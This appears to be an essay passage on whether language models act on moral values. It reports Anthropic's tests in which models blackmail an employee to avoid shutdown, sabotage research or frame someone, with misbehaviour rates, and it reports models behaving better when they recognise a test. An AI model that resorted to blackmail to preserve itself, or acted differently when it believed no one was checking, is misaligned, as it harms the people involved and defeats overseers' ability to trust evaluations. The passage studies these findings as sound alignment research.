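### From answers to conduct

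A model may reason well about what someone else should do and still act badly itself, just as a doctor may warn patients about smoking and still smoke. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and think that language models are much better at understanding them.

Anthropic tests how its models behave in fictional situations where they can gain something by acting badly. In one, a model has access to company emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model could use the affair to blackmail him. In others, the model can sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of such tests on average.

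In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of reducing this figure. Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Using examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained its refusal lowered it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1 per cent.

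A low score on a test is less impressive if the training closely resembled the test. Another training set therefore used conversations in which a *user* has the moral problem, such as whether to evade oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations involved no tools, no threat of shutdown and no temptation for the assistant itself. Training on them improved the test results as much as training on the largest set of examples resembling the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader automated audit, where the examples resembling the test had helped little.

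The effect of the training depended on what the advice said. A model had drafted each reply and then rewritten it to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19 per cent, barely lower than before, so practice at talking about dilemmas was not enough by itself.

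Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. An observer who saw only the blackmail test would have thought the two models equally good.

Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over to some new situations, but mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, and they don't know whether the methods will work as well on more capable ones. They also say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that fully aligning the most advanced models will require additional methods.

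### What transfer shows

Behaviour can fit a moral rule in more situations without that rule guiding it. The God-fearing shopkeeper was fair in every sale because he wanted to avoid punishment. Similarly, the training on advice may have changed the model's conduct without giving it moral values that guide what it does.

Transfer is evidence about what causes the model's behaviour. If the model had learned a separate habit for each kind of situation, lessons about advising a user should not have affected what it did with Kyle's emails. The improvement suggests that something inside the model influences both its advice and its handling of the emails, much as a single component affected every answer about the Eiffel Tower in Budding's example. It does not show what this internal cause responds to.

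An experiment with cheese preferences shows how little good examples reveal by themselves about the values behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small language model on different documents. One copy's documents explained preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and the other's explained them by an attachment to America. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing these preferences, which someone might hold because they value either affordable things or American things.

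The copies differed on topics other than cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Like the shopkeepers, they behaved alike only in familiar cases. The documents had determined which pattern each copy extended to new ones.

The first copy now ranks many kinds of things by how affordable they are. If values are rankings that motivate choice, that is a reasonable sign of a value. But the documents describe what the model is like, so it may instead have learned to answer as the model they describe would. It would then prefer the cheaper painting because the described character would, and the interests of people with little money might play no part.

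This matters for blackmail, though not for cheese. A model might leave Kyle alone because blackmail would hurt him, or because that is how Claude behaves in the documents. After the training on advice, the model's written reasoning included both kinds of consideration. The model wrote that the blackmail was "manipulative and unethical" and would violate Kyle's privacy, but it also wrote about what kind of AI system deserves to be trusted.

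Kutasov and colleagues report a finding that favours the explanation by character, at least for the model before this new training. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it chose sabotage much more often when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. The system's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so by the standard that Haas and her co-authors propose, the model failed a test of competence in its conduct.

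A woman may also be honest partly because she thinks of herself as an honest person, and we wouldn't usually say she lacks moral values. But we would start to wonder whether she had them if she stole whenever people called her by a different name. Repeating the test with several names after the training on advice would show whether the model's good conduct still depended on the character. If it no longer did, concern for the people affected would be a better explanation than it is now.

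Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a document for guiding a model's behaviour, all with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. For one model, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the rules alone, 12 per cent with the more detailed rules and 2 per cent with the explanations.

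The shop's refund program had this problem, since it could always find a misleading reply that its written code didn't forbid. Explaining a rule seems to help a model apply it as intended. That brings the model's behaviour closer to that of a person with the relevant values, but the model could also behave this way because it has learned that arguments against a rule's purpose rarely appear beside explanations of it.

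### Models that recognise a test

All these tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda discusses an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. It might have behaved well because of how its actions would affect people, or because it expected somebody to be checking.

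In 2025, when they first published the blackmail test, Aengus Lynch and colleagues found signs that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. They sorted the responses of Claude Opus 4 by what it had written about its situation. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A model's behaviour in a test it recognises can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

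However, these beliefs were not assigned at random, and a model that has already decided against blackmail may be more likely to remark that the scenario looks like a test. *HarvestBench* avoided this problem by controlling when the models were told about the evaluation. Telling them made Claude Sonnet 5 more careful but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5.

Recognising a test can also remove a moral reason to behave well. If Kyle doesn't exist, blackmailing him hurts nobody, and even a kind person may do terrible things in a video game. So a model that behaves *worse* when it recognises a test might still have moral values. Opus 4 instead behaved worse when it said the victim was real, which is much harder to reconcile with concern for the victim.

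Researchers can try to make tests harder to recognise. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training ended before the blackmail test was published, so that training couldn't have included descriptions of it. In January 2026, Anthropic released a version of its auditing tool, Petri, with more realistic scenarios. But a model may still detect that a story is invented from other signs, such as how conveniently the emails about Kyle's affair turn up. Even if it doesn't mention a test, it may have recognised one.

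### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also interfere with a model's recognition that it is being tested, instead of disguising the test. While a model processes a text, its activity at each stage is a long list of numbers, and certain directions in these numbers correspond, at least roughly, to features of the text. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions associated with recognising a test and suppressed them during Sonnet 4.5's misalignment tests. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

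This is better evidence than sorting responses by what the model wrote, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. It suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the perfect score. It may not have been the only reason, since the model could also have had moral concerns too weak to decide every case. Suppressing part of a model's activity may also disrupt it in other ways, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of suppressing unrelated directions.

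The same method could be used on moral considerations themselves. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) builds "moral concept vectors" from short stories based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each vector is a list of numbers that gives a direction in the model's activity.

A simplified example shows how such a vector could help test for guidance. Suppose a researcher records only two numbers from a model's activity. They average (3, 1) for stories where somebody suffers harm and (1, 1) for similar stories without harm. The difference, (2, 0), is a candidate for the model's representation of harm. Later, the model is choosing between two actions, and its activity is (2.5, 4). The researcher subtracts the vector, which leaves (0.5, 4), and lets the model continue. If this switches the model's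 choice from the less harmful action to the more harmful one, and subtracting other vectors of the same size does not, then whatever the vector represents was helping to cause the less harmful choice.

Like the experiments on altruism in the game of dividing money, this would identify a cause inside the model. But the vector might represent something that usually accompanies harm, such as an unhappy ending, the word "hurt" or the expectation that readers will disapprove. The test then couldn't distinguish a model that avoids harm from one that avoids disapproval.

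Combining this method with changes to the case would help separate these possibilities. A vector for harm should be active when a model processes Ethan's story about the thin children, even though the story never mentions neglect. It should become less active if the story adds that the children are well fed and have just finished a long race, but not if the walls change colour. It should also stay active when the model predicts that everyone will approve of the harm. If suppressing the vector then made the model ignore the children, both when advising Ethan and when it had to decide whether to call for help itself, that would be good evidence that their welfare had been guiding its behaviour.
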